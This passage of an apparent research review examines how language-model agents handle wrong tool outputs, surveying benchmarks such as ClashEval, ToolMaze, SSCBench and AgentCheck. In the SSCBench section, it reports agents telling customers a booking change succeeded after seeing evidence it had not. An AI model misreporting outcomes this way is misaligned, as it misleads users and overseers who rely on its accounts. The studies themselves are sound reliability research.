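| Places | 57.5 | 87.7 |
| Names | 44.5 | 84.7 |
| Drug doses | 57.8 | 81.8 |
| Years | 54.0 | 77.3 |
| Olympic records | 62.8 | 49.8 |
| News | 8.8 | 46.9 |

GPT-4o did best on Olympic records, yet it was hardly more confident there than on news, where it was nearly always wrong. Llama-3's confidence averaged 73.2%, but it got 22.8% of the questions right.

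### A correction that compares two confidences

A model may do better to keep its own answer when it is less confident in the passage's. Wu and colleagues therefore had each model answer with and without the passage, and kept whichever answer had the higher average token probability.

Suppose the correct year is 1976, the passage says 1987, and the model writes each year as two tokens. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Without the passage, the model writes "197" with probability 0.90 and "6" with probability 0.80. With it, the model writes "198" with probability 0.98 and "7" with probability 0.94. Then

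$$c(1976) = \sqrt{0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 0.85, \qquad c(1987) = \sqrt{0.98 \times 0.94} \approx 0.96,$$

and the correction keeps the wrong year. Copying from a passage is easy, so answers given with one tend to have very high probabilities whether or not the passage is right.

To allow for this, a second version compares percentiles. If 0.85 is higher than 70% of the model's confidences without a passage, and 0.96 is higher than only 40% of its confidences with one, this calibrated version chooses 1976.

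The table shows how well both versions worked, in percent, only for cases in which either the model or the passage was right, but not both. The paper gives both kinds of error as shares of all these cases. Its figures imply that it weights the two groups equally, so the last two columns double those shares to approximate the shares within each group.

| Model | Correction | Correct answers | Wrong passage accepted | Correct passage ignored |
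|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5 | 61 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 69.3 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Calibrated | 75.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9 | 63 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 59.6 | 51 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibrated | 70.1 | 22 | 29 |
| Llama-3 | None | 50.0 | 53 | 4 |
| Llama-3 | Plain | 55.6 | 47 | 9 |
| Llama-3 | Calibrated | 64.9 | 22 | 38 |

The probabilities contain useful information. The calibrated version reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 57.5% when Wu and colleagues swapped answers at random until the model ignored correct passages equally often.

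The gain depends heavily on how often the passage is wrong. For GPT-4o, the calibrated version prevents about 39 errors per 100 wrong passages and causes about 13 per 100 correct ones. It therefore prevents as many errors as it causes when the passage is wrong in $13/(13+39) = 25\%$ of these disputes. For Llama-3, the threshold is about 52%. In the earlier example of a student and a calculator, the calculator is wrong in about 2% of disagreements, so the correction would cause more errors than it prevented.

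It also requires token probabilities, which not every model provides. Reasoning models pose another problem, because a model that has worked out an answer in writing will usually repeat it with a probability close to 1, even if the answer is wrong.

Later papers measure confidence in other ways. *LLM Microscope* (2025) asks a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with and without a passage, and takes the difference. If the model can judge the quality of a passage, a correct one should raise its confidence more than an incorrect one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and has it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much a passage reduces the model's uncertainty and whether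 its answers stay the same without the passage. Researchers can also ask a model how hard a problem is, but *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes this from how sure the model is of its answer. In an experiment with a faulty tool, researchers would need to measure confidence before the tool returns anything, because a high rating afterwards might reflect trust in the tool.

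### Six predictors of rejection

Sun and colleagues examined whether six features made a wrong calculator result easier to detect. They compared rejection rates in the test where models only had to accept or reject each result.

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Numeric difference from the correct answer | Little apparent relation |
| Number of changed characters | More changes, more rejections |
| Type of alteration | The easiest type varied by model |
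| Size of the numbers in the equation | Fewer rejections with large numbers |
| Size of the correct answer | Sharp fall above one million for every model |
| Whether the model could solve the equation | More rejections on equations it found easy |

The number of changed characters is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. This can differ from the size of the numeric change. Changing 123 to −123 takes one insertion and shifts the value by 246, while changing 123 to 119 takes two replacements and shifts it by 4. In the experiment, the two measures correlated at only 0.49. Sun and colleagues see the result as a sign that models memorise strings of digits instead of doing arithmetic.

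The paper's data give a reason to doubt this. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 detected reversed signs most reliably, even though a reversed sign changes only one character. GPT-3.5 and Command-R did best with changes of magnitude, and Command-R+ with a wrong last digit. Most models also detected a wrong last digit more reliably than a wrong digit elsewhere, although both change one character. People also find the last digit easier to check, because they can work it out without doing the rest of the calculation.

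The experiment's design may explain why numeric difference had a weak effect. Each equation had a single alteration, and one wrong digit can change a seven-digit answer by millions but a two-digit answer by at most 90. The largest differences were therefore mostly in equations with large numbers, which the models found hardest to check. Absolute difference may also be the wrong scale. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) compared several distances as predictors of how similar models consider two numbers, and found that a logarithmic distance fitted better than absolute difference.

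The drop above a million has a similar problem. The easy and medium equations used numbers up to 100, so their answers could not exceed one million. Every larger answer came from the hard equations and involved at least one multiplication, usually of several large numbers. The models may have struggled with the multiplication rather than the length of the answer.

Sun and colleagues sorted the equations into those a model solved directly, those it solved only with written reasoning or worked examples, and those it never solved. Being able to solve an equation helped a model reject wrong results, but the larger models rejected most of them even for equations they never solved.

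### Graded errors in current models

The code-executor test by Yang and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They drew the size of each error at random, independently of the problem, and gave the models all 300 problems with both a mild error and a severe one, half of them with the sign reversed. The table shows adoption rates in percent for seven of the 14 models and the average for all 14.

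| Model | Mild | Severe | Mild, sign kept | Mild, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.3 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4 | 5.8 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 26.8 | 88.2 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.4 | 37.6 | 73.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8 | 40.1 | 75.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0 | 52.3 | 78.9 | 37.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
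| All 14 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 56.3 | 14.7 |

The size of the error affects some models more than others. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma-4-31B accepted far fewer severe errors than mild ones, while GPT-OSS-120B still accepted more than half of the severe ones. Reversing the sign affected every model in the table more than using a larger factor did.

The type of calculation mattered as well. These are rates for mild errors, pooled over all 14 models.

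| Operation | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Remainder | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Division | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| Multiplication | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| Power | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| Logarithm | 57.1 | 57.7 |

Even when the sign was correct, models adopted 20.5% of the wrong sums and 64.4% of the wrong products, so obvious sign errors don't explain the difference between operations. The difference also appears in the override rates, so being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't mean a model will check it. Models seem to check more often when checking is easy.

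For search and summaries, Yang and colleagues grouped the items by how likely the models were to know them. The rates in the table are again pooled and cover only the most plausible alterations.

| Items | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that never change | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| Facts that change slowly | 66.1 | 53.6 |
| Facts that change fast | 76.6 | 56.1 |
| Papers from before the models' training ended | 24.0 | 18.8 |
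| Nineteenth-century novels | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| Papers from after the models' training ended | 55.4 | 49.4 |

With all models pooled, adoption was 17 points higher for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones, but the override rate was only 2 points higher. Fast-changing facts probably raise adoption mainly because models more often lack the answer or have learned an outdated one. The effect on adoption varied widely between models. Adoption by Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 20.2% on permanent facts to 62.9% on fast-changing ones, while adoption by GPT-5.4-nano fell from 89.2% to 82.9%.

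The override rate means something different for the newest papers, because the models can't have known them. When the models stated the main claim correctly without the sub-agent, they had presumably guessed it from the title, and it is reasonable to give up a guess after reading a summary.

### Testing three explanations

One explanation is that models judge a value by its plausibility and reject one that couldn't be right. Powers and logarithms test this, because none of the powers could be negative but logarithms can. On powers, seven models adopted between 48% and 50% of the wrong results. About half of the errors kept the correct sign, so these models probably accepted nearly all of those and almost none of the impossible negative results. On logarithms, GPT-5.4-mini adopted 98.7% of the wrong results and GPT-OSS-120B adopted all of them, so both must have accepted reversed signs too.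 The search results also fit this explanation, since models adopted a real answer that was easy to confuse with the correct one far more often than an unrelated one.

The evidence fits less well with the idea that models compare numbers as strings. Even a mild error usually changes most of the digits, as when 7.047 becomes 8.809, yet models adopted 56.3% of these results when the sign was correct. When the sign was also reversed, which adds or removes only a minus sign, adoption fell to 14.7%. If adoption depended on the number of changed characters, one more character shouldn't have had such a large effect.

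Weak prior knowledge explains part of the pattern. Models in *ClashEval* deferred more when they were less confident, and those tested by Yang and colleagues deferred more on recent papers. But Yang and colleagues' models also gave up correct answers on more than half of the permanent facts they knew. The items counted as known probably include some that a model was barely sure of, but the researchers didn't measure token probabilities, which could have separated these from the items it knew well.

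*ClashEval* and the code-executor test separate the size of an error from the difficulty of the item, because the same items appear with small and large errors, but the analysis by Sun and colleagues does not. None of the three studies separates confidence from difficulty. They measured what models knew or how sure they were but didn't change it, and questions that models are confident about may differ in other ways, such as having more famous subjects.

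### Whether small errors pass unnoticed

These studies don't establish a size below which errors go undetected. The smallest numerical error in *ClashEval* was 20%. About half of the mild errors in the code-executor test had a $p$ below 10, but Yang and colleagues report a single adoption rate for all values of $p$ from 1 to 100.

Agents are unlikely to have a single threshold for noticing errors across all tasks. Most models in the word-problem experiment by Adeniji and colleagues could do the sums exactly, so they rarely used a wrong result, even though many of these results were off by only 1 or 2. An agent that can only estimate will miss more errors. For the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, an estimate of "just above 7" rules out 8.809, which is 25% too high, but not 7.117, which is 1% too high and still wrong for a task that asks for three decimal places. Students in the rigged-calculator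 studies also caught the larger error mainly when the wording gave them a rough answer to compare it with.

Researchers could look for such thresholds by plotting adoption against $p$ separately for each operation, using only errors with the correct sign. If adoption of small errors stays low for addition but not for logarithms, the threshold depends on how precisely the model can check the result. The dangerous errors would then be those too small for the agent to notice but large enough to change the task's outcome.

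## Injected faults in multi-step API tasks

Airlines, shops and calendar apps let other programs read and change their records through APIs (application programming interfaces). An agent that uses APIs to rebook a flight or return an order usually makes several calls, and later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. A wrong result can therefore lead to a wrong action, such as charging the wrong card, as well as a wrong answer. Unlike in most single-question tests, the agent can also reread a record to check whether a change took effect.

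### ToolMaze

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues released ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools modelled on real services. Language models combined these tools into 400 tasks, each with a dependency graph that shows which calls need the output of other calls. For example, if a user with a euro account asks for Apple's share price, the agent has to look up the price before converting it to euros.

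A quarter of the tasks are simple chains in which no tool has a substitute. In another quarter, one step has a substitute tool. In a third quarter, the agent can choose between separate series of tools. The hardest quarter combine several of these choices and take 11 calls on average.

Every task has a clean version and four faulty ones. The faulty tool either returns an error message or silently returns wrong content, and the fault either occurs once or persists. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for eight of the nine models.

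| Model | No fault | One-off error message | Persistent error message | One-off silent fault | Persistent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
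| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 42.5 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 40.5 | 16.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the most tasks when no fault was injected, but only about 6% with either kind of silent fault. No model in the table solved more than 12% with a silent fault. GPT-5.5, the ninth model, solved 70.0% of the clean tasks and averaged 31.2% across the four kinds of fault.

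### Errors that should be easy to see

These scores are surprisingly low given that the silent faults in ToolMaze are meant to be easy to spot. A language model wrote them under instructions to make the corruption "OBVIOUS when read by a human or AI" and detectable by common sense, without outside checks. The prompt's examples include a city at −50°C, a negative price, a list of two items with a stated total of ten, a confirmed booking with no booking number, and the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing.

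These faults are more like the −441.60 euros in the refund example than the 414.60, so ToolMaze doesn't show how agents handle believable errors. Agents would probably do even worse with those, since models in the search and code tests by Yang and colleagues adopted plausible values much more often than absurd ones.

In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues measure whether the agent recovers and finishes the task, not whether it adopts the wrong content, so a low success rate doesn't mean that agents believed the absurd values. In one of their examples, an agent recognised that a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data but called the next tool anyway. The task was a simple chain, so the agent should have stopped, and the run counts as a failure even though the agent detected the fault.

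The instructions also made recovery harder by requiring agents to complete every part of the task and forbidding them to replace a tool result with their own knowledge. An agent that knew Beijing's time zone therefore wasn't allowed to correct a wrong one, whereas agents in the calculator experiments often corrected wrong sums. It had to repeat the call, find another tool or stop, but the standard prompt didn't mention stopping.

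### A warning about faulty tools

Zhu and colleagues repeated the faulty runs with a prompt that warned agents about tool failures. They told agents to check returned data for incoherence, unreasonable values and missing fields. They also told agents that other combinations of tools might work, and to stop and explain the problem if none did. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with this prompt.

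| Model | One-off error message | Persistent error message | One-off silent fault | Persistent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.3 | 37.0 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48.5 | 27.8 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
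| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

The warning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro most, raising its score on one-off silent faults from 6.8% to 43.3%. MiniMax-M2.7 gained almost nothing on silent faults. Because the prompt changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the gain came from greater suspicion and how much from permission to stop. Permission to stop probably mattered a lot for Gemini, whose success rate rose from 9% to 60% in simple chains with a persistent error message. Stopping is the only right response in those chains, and the error message was just as visible without the warning.

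According to the paper, only the faulty runs used the new prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether the warning makes agents reject correct results.

Success also depends on the rest of the task, so Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, the share of exposed runs in which the agent responded properly to the fault, whether or not it completed the task. With the warning, the average recovery rate across all nine models was 81.4% for one-off error messages and 27.7% for one-off silent faults. For persistent faults, it was 38.1% with an error message and 17.6% without one.

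The paper also concludes that agents waste many calls after silent faults, but its evidence for this is weak. It defines the cost of recovery as

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)} & \text{if the agent completes the task} \\ 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the number of calls from the first faulty return to the end of the run and $c^*$ is the smallest number that would have been enough. Any failed run gets the maximum cost, even if the agent made no unnecessary calls. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 74.8% of the tasks with a persistent silent fault, and its average cost was 73.3%. The cost therefore mostly repeats the failure rate.

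### Whether the agent had seen the evidence

An agent that adopts a wrong value may have ignored evidence against that value or never seen any. ToolMaze doesn't distinguish these two possibilities, but SSCBench, the October 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues, does. Its airline and shop tasks come from the existing benchmark τ-bench. It has 30 cases for each of four faults, and five models completed 1,191 runs with injected faults. The results below use only the 536 runs that were a model's first on a given case, so each case counts at most once per model.

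He and colleagues compare two moments in each run. $T_E$ is the step at which the agent has received enough counterevidence to contradict the wrong value. $T_S$ is the first message or action after the fault that depends on the affected fact. There are three possibilities:

$$\begin{aligned} T_E < T_S &: \text{the evidence arrived before the first use} \\ T_S < T_E < \infty &: \text{it arrived afterwards} \\ T_E = \infty &: \text{it never arrived} \end{aligned}$$

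"Arrived" means only that the information was in the text the model received. The model may not have noticed it or connected it with the wrong value.

The table shows when the evidence arrived for each fault and how many runs adopted the wrong content.

| Fault | What contradicts it | Before first use | Afterwards | Never | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated before the outbound flight | Outbound date in the same result | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
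| Wrong type of payment | Payment ID in the same result | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | The shop's product record | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Success message for a booking change that never happened | Reading the booking again | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

When the return date was altered, every run adopted the wrong date, even though the agent always had the evidence in time to catch the error. This is the clearest case of agents failing to use evidence they had. But adoption includes repeating the date to the customer as fact, so it didn't always lead to a wrong booking.

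Agents also had evidence against the payment fault, but they adopted the false output in only 59% of runs. To detect the fault, an agent had to match the payment's ID to the right payment type. He et al. included a case only if the agent had information that established this match, because a pattern in the IDs' format would not be enough.

For the ordered items, the timing of the evidence varied. The product record lists an item's available versions, but it contradicts the wrong option only once the agent can tell which version the customer ordered. Excluding ten control cases, agents adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence came first and in 32 of 33 when it came later. Under a stricter rule for including cases, the figures were 6 of 13 and 16 of 16.

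### Success messages for changes that never happened

The fourth fault in SSCBench, the false success message for a flight change, affects an action instead of information. The table shows when each model saw the unchanged booking, relative to when it first relied on the update.

| Model | Runs | Before first use | Afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
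| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Agents relied on the update in 101 of 141 runs, an overall adoption rate of 72%. They had seen the unchanged booking beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, so the rate does not measure how often they ignored the evidence. They saw the booking afterwards in another 27 runs and never saw it in the other 57.

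In 57 runs, agents had seen evidence that the success message was false, and they adopted the message anyway in 17 of them (30%). This rate excludes the other 84 runs because the agents had not seen the evidence; they adopted the message in all of those. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted it in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked at the booking again, so those runs don't show whether it ignores evidence.

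The counts also imply that DeepSeek Flash accounts for 13 or 14 of the 17 runs in which an agent disregarded the evidence, so in this test ignoring counterevidence was mainly a problem with that one model. Three of the other models usually failed to read the booking in time. GPT-5.6 Luna read it first in every run and adopted the false message only once.

That is still a weakness, since He and colleagues had confirmed that a check was possible in every case, but it is more understandable. According to the tool's documentation, a success message means the change is saved, and programs normally rely on such messages. An agent that reread every record after every change would make many unnecessary calls.

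Whether agents checked evidently depended on the interface as well as the model. In 115 matched pairs of runs, He and colleagues tested the effect of removing a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. Without the cue, the number of runs in which the agent saw the unchanged booking in time fell from 54 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

Another test altered the booking to match the false success message. Agents then repeated the message's claim in all 56 runs, up from 47 of 56, which suggests that the real booking had stopped some agents from repeating it.

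Nearly all the agents that saw the unchanged booking only after claiming success later withdrew the claim, but 14 of the 17 that had seen it beforehand and still claimed success never did. Withdrawing the claim doesn't undo any harm already done, for example if the customer has cancelled another flight.

The stage at which the evidence arrives can vary between runs of the same model on the same case. When He and colleagues repeated the runs for three models, it varied in 11 of 89 combinations of model and case. Researchers therefore need to establish separately for each run what the agent had seen.

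### Silent faults in other benchmarks

Several other benchmarks from 2026 include silent faults, though most mix them with explicit errors or other problems. AgentNoiseBench, for example, adds noise to users' messages as well as tool results. He and colleagues describe AgentChaos as altering responses from the language model's API rather than from an ordinary tool.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) report silent faults separately. Their program records an agent's tool results, then reruns the task with one result altered. Four of their 12 fault types give the agent a bad result without an error message, and each of these four has ten scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios each agent handled properly. The two Gemini agents use the same model in different agent programs.

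| Agent | Outdated data | Contradictory data | Wrong topic | Empty result | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 29 |
| Gemini, direct | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Gemini, step by step | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Llama | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Together, the agents passed 95 of 200 scenarios (47.5%), compared with 92% for faults such as timeouts and refused permissions. To pass, an agent generally had to acknowledge the problem, for instance by telling the user that an outdated figure might not be current. The scores therefore reflect how often agents disclosed problems more than how often they completed tasks.

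In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the number as current. The other two gave a recent figure of about 1.43 billion.

The agents did far better when a result contained a made-up claim, passing 49 of 50 scenarios. Mazumder and Lia count these as security tests, and an agent could pass just by not repeating the claim. The different scoring makes it hard to compare this result with the adoption rates in other studies.

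They also tried to improve the Llama agent, the weakest of the five. Automatic retries solved most of its timeout problems. Retries don't help if the source is still out of date, though, and no combination of fixes got the agent past 4 of 10 on outdated data.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks, and tests 12 models on it. No condition has a tool return a wrong value, because the prompt used to create faults included an instruction not to overwrite the original data. The closest condition is a conflict between sources, where results are incomplete or disagree. The models solved an average of 32% of these tasks. They solved 58% when a result was correct but in an unexpected format, such as a number with an added unit or inside another field. The 58% measures how well models read unfamiliar formats, not whether they accept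 false content.

### How common silent faults are

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on reported problems with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, whereas most researchers choose the faults themselves. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects and used GPT-4o to sort them by type of failure and how long the failure lasted.

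Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the resulting fault mix, and delays or missing responses another 9.7%. The remaining 19.1% were silent errors in the content. Some of these changed the data type, for example from text to a number, which an output schema can catch. Without them, the share of well-formed but wrong results was about 15%. The true share could be higher, because people can report a silent fault only if they notice it.

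Of the 1,889 reports in the mix that described a clearly wrong output, 1,733 were about faults that lasted until someone fixed them. A benchmark in which a retry usually solves the problem may therefore make recovery look too easy. But one-off faults are less likely to reach a public list of bugs, since they disappear before anyone can investigate.

Iannillo and colleagues then injected this mix into 25 tasks. The average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The main results combine all the faults, so they don't show how much of the fall came from silent ones. The injected errors also weren't necessarily believable, because the program made them by replacing random characters or words.

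### Larger models

Larger models usually complete more tasks, but these studies give little reason to expect size alone to make them much better at handling faulty tools. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models in ToolMaze. With a tenfold increase in size, clean success rose by 17.9 percentage points, but the recovery rate for explicit and silent faults combined rose by only 4.9 points.

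Six models are a small sample, and they come from four developers, so the larger ones may differ in training as well as size. The two Qwen3.5 models allow a closer comparison. The versions with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters solved nearly the same share of clean tasks (42.0% and 41.5%). With one-off silent faults and no warning, the larger model solved 3.3% and the smaller one 6.3%.

Iannillo and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model at two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Under faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its clean score than the smaller one. The estimated difference in share was −0.009, but the confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so model size could still have a considerable effect in either direction.

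SSCBench gives another example of a more capable model doing worse, although it wasn't designed to test model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread a booking after the false success message, while the lighter DeepSeek Flash usually did.

### Accepting a value or failing to find another route

An agent can fail a task because it accepts the wrong value, or because it notices the fault and can't find a way around it. The ToolMaze results roughly separate these two causes. A one-off fault disappears if the agent repeats the call, whether or not there was an error message. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 75.5% of tasks with a one-off error message, almost the same as its clean score, but only 27.8% with a one-off silent fault. Since repeating the call would have fixed either fault, most of the 48-point gap must come from runs where the agent didn't notice the fault, or noticed it and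 carried on.

With persistent faults, finding another route was the larger problem for this model. Even when an error message clearly identified the failed tool, the model's success rate was 39.5%, about 37 points below its score without faults. The rate fell another 14 points when the fault was silent.

Success also depended on the layout of the task. With a persistent silent fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 48% of the tasks in which one step had a substitute, 16% of those in which it had to switch to a different series of tools, and 12% of the simple chains, in which it had to stop.

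However, a substitute tool also helped with one-off silent faults, where repeating the call would have been enough. The model solved 51% of those tasks when a substitute existed and 8% in simple chains. With one-off error messages, it solved about 80% of both kinds of task, so the chains themselves weren't harder. Some agents may have called both interchangeable tools out of habit and gotten a correct value without noticing the fault.

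Tian and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. They took 200 tasks from ToolBench-X and gave five models a second attempt at the ones they had failed. A short description of what was wrong with the tools raised the models' overall accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without a description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. The agents could often find another way to complete a task once told what the problem was.

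This comparison somewhat favours the description, because the standard instructions allowed agents without it only one retry of a failed tool. It also covers all the faults in ToolBench-X, most of which aren't silent. In ToolMaze, by contrast, agents often failed to recover from a persistent fault even when an error message identified the failed tool. Those messages don't suggest what to do next, whereas the descriptions in ToolBench-X were written to support recovery.

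## Following one wrong value through a run

A wrong value can do damage long after the tool that returned it is working normally again, because the agent copies the value into later calls, whose results then depend on it. To measure the damage, researchers change one value, leave the other tool calls alone, and compare the outcome with a run in which that value was correct.

### How a wrong value spreads

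Suppose a customer returns an item that cost 480 dollars, and the agent has to refund the price in euros at a rate of 0.92 euros per dollar. The order lookup swaps two digits and returns 408. The other tools work correctly.

| Call | Result without the fault | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the price | 480 dollars | 408 dollars |
| Convert to euros | 441.60 euros | 375.36 euros |
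| Issue the refund | "Refunded 441.60 euros" | "Refunded 375.36 euros" |

The application adds 408 to the conversation, where it looks like any other result, and the agent uses it in its call to the converter. The converter multiplies correctly, so its result fits the price in the order. The refund tool then confirms the amount it received. If the agent checks its work at this point, it will find that 408 × 0.92 is 375.36 and that the confirmation shows the same amount, even though the customer is still owed 66.24 euros.

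Three results now agree, but they all rest on one reading of the price. A later result $r$ is evidence about an earlier value $v$ only if it would probably have been different had $v$ been wrong:

$$\frac{P(v \text{ right} \mid r)}{P(v \text{ wrong} \mid r)} = \frac{P(v \text{ right})}{P(v \text{ wrong})} \times \frac{P(r \mid v \text{ right})}{P(r \mid v \text{ wrong})}$$

Given an input of 408, the converter returns 375.36 whatever the item really cost, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. To check a value, an agent needs a call that doesn't take that value as its input. A payment record would be evidence because it doesn't depend on what the order lookup returned. If it shows a charge of 480 dollars, the 408 is almost certainly wrong.

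The damage from a wrong value may only show up late. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) split 620 science problems into 3 to 13 turns that build on each other, and altered information during them, including the task's wording and evidence as well as tool results. Some alterations had no visible effect for several turns. Once an error had spread beyond the turn where it first appeared, it was more likely to persist than to be corrected.

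The wrong value harms different things depending on where the agent uses it. If the customer had only asked how much the refund would be, the reply would be wrong but the shop's records would be unaffected. This probably explains why the simulated records in Kraishan's trials ended up almost as they would have without the fault, even though agents often missed a wrong value.

### Paired runs and resumed runs

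Researchers isolate the effect of one fault in two ways. The paired design matches each faulty run with a clean run by the same model, and both start from the beginning. This shows how the agent behaves when it takes every step itself, but the two runs can also differ by chance. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs left the records in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agreement ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking to 41.7% for three other models.

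A single pair therefore says little about what the fault did. Over many pairs, researchers can count how many tasks the agent got wrong only with the fault ($b$) and how many it got wrong only without it ($c$). With $n$ pairs, the estimated effect on the error rate is

$$\frac{b - c}{n}.$$

Subtracting $c$ removes changes that would have happened anyway, provided chance is equally likely to push results in either direction.

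In the resumed design, researchers take a recorded run, replace one result, and let the agent continue from there, so everything before that point stays identical. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used the same idea to test a repair. An agent doing simulated household tasks received an outdated description of its surroundings. The researchers continued the run twice from the same state and gave the agent a fresh look at its surroundings in only one continuation. In both, the model always picked its most probable next token, so the fresh look should account for any difference.

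Xiao and colleagues distinguish rescues, where a new observation turned failure into success, from harms, where it turned success into failure. A net gain of three tasks in a hundred could come from three rescues and no harms, or from 20 rescues and 17 harms. Even a correct new observation can disrupt a run that was going well.

Researchers often resume from runs that succeeded, but a model that succeeded once may fail on a second attempt even if nothing is changed. The design therefore also needs resumed runs that keep the original result. If the recorded history came from another system, the agent also has to continue work it might have done differently.

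### One wrong argument in the first call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used the paired design with seven models and simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the faulty runs, a program intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, the agent asked for the weather in London, but the tool received a request for Manchester. Other substitutions were a different patient, a related drug, and a date 180 days off.

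The fault is therefore in the tool's input rather than the tool itself. To the agent this can look much like a silent tool fault. Some substitutions were probably easier to spot, such as the identifier of a calendar event that doesn't exist. Only the first call was affected, so an agent that repeated it would have got the right data.

Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the fault to 74.5% with it, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). With the fault, agents failed 286 (55%) of the 516 tasks they had solved without it, and solved 47 tasks they had failed without it.

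| Model | Errors without the fault (%) | Errors with the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| o3-mini | 22.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9 | 95.4 |

The last two models only look robust because they often ran no tools, so a wrong argument could do no harm. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran none in 165 of its 175 faulty runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95. Much of this happened because the test program ended the run without carrying out the call whenever a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message.

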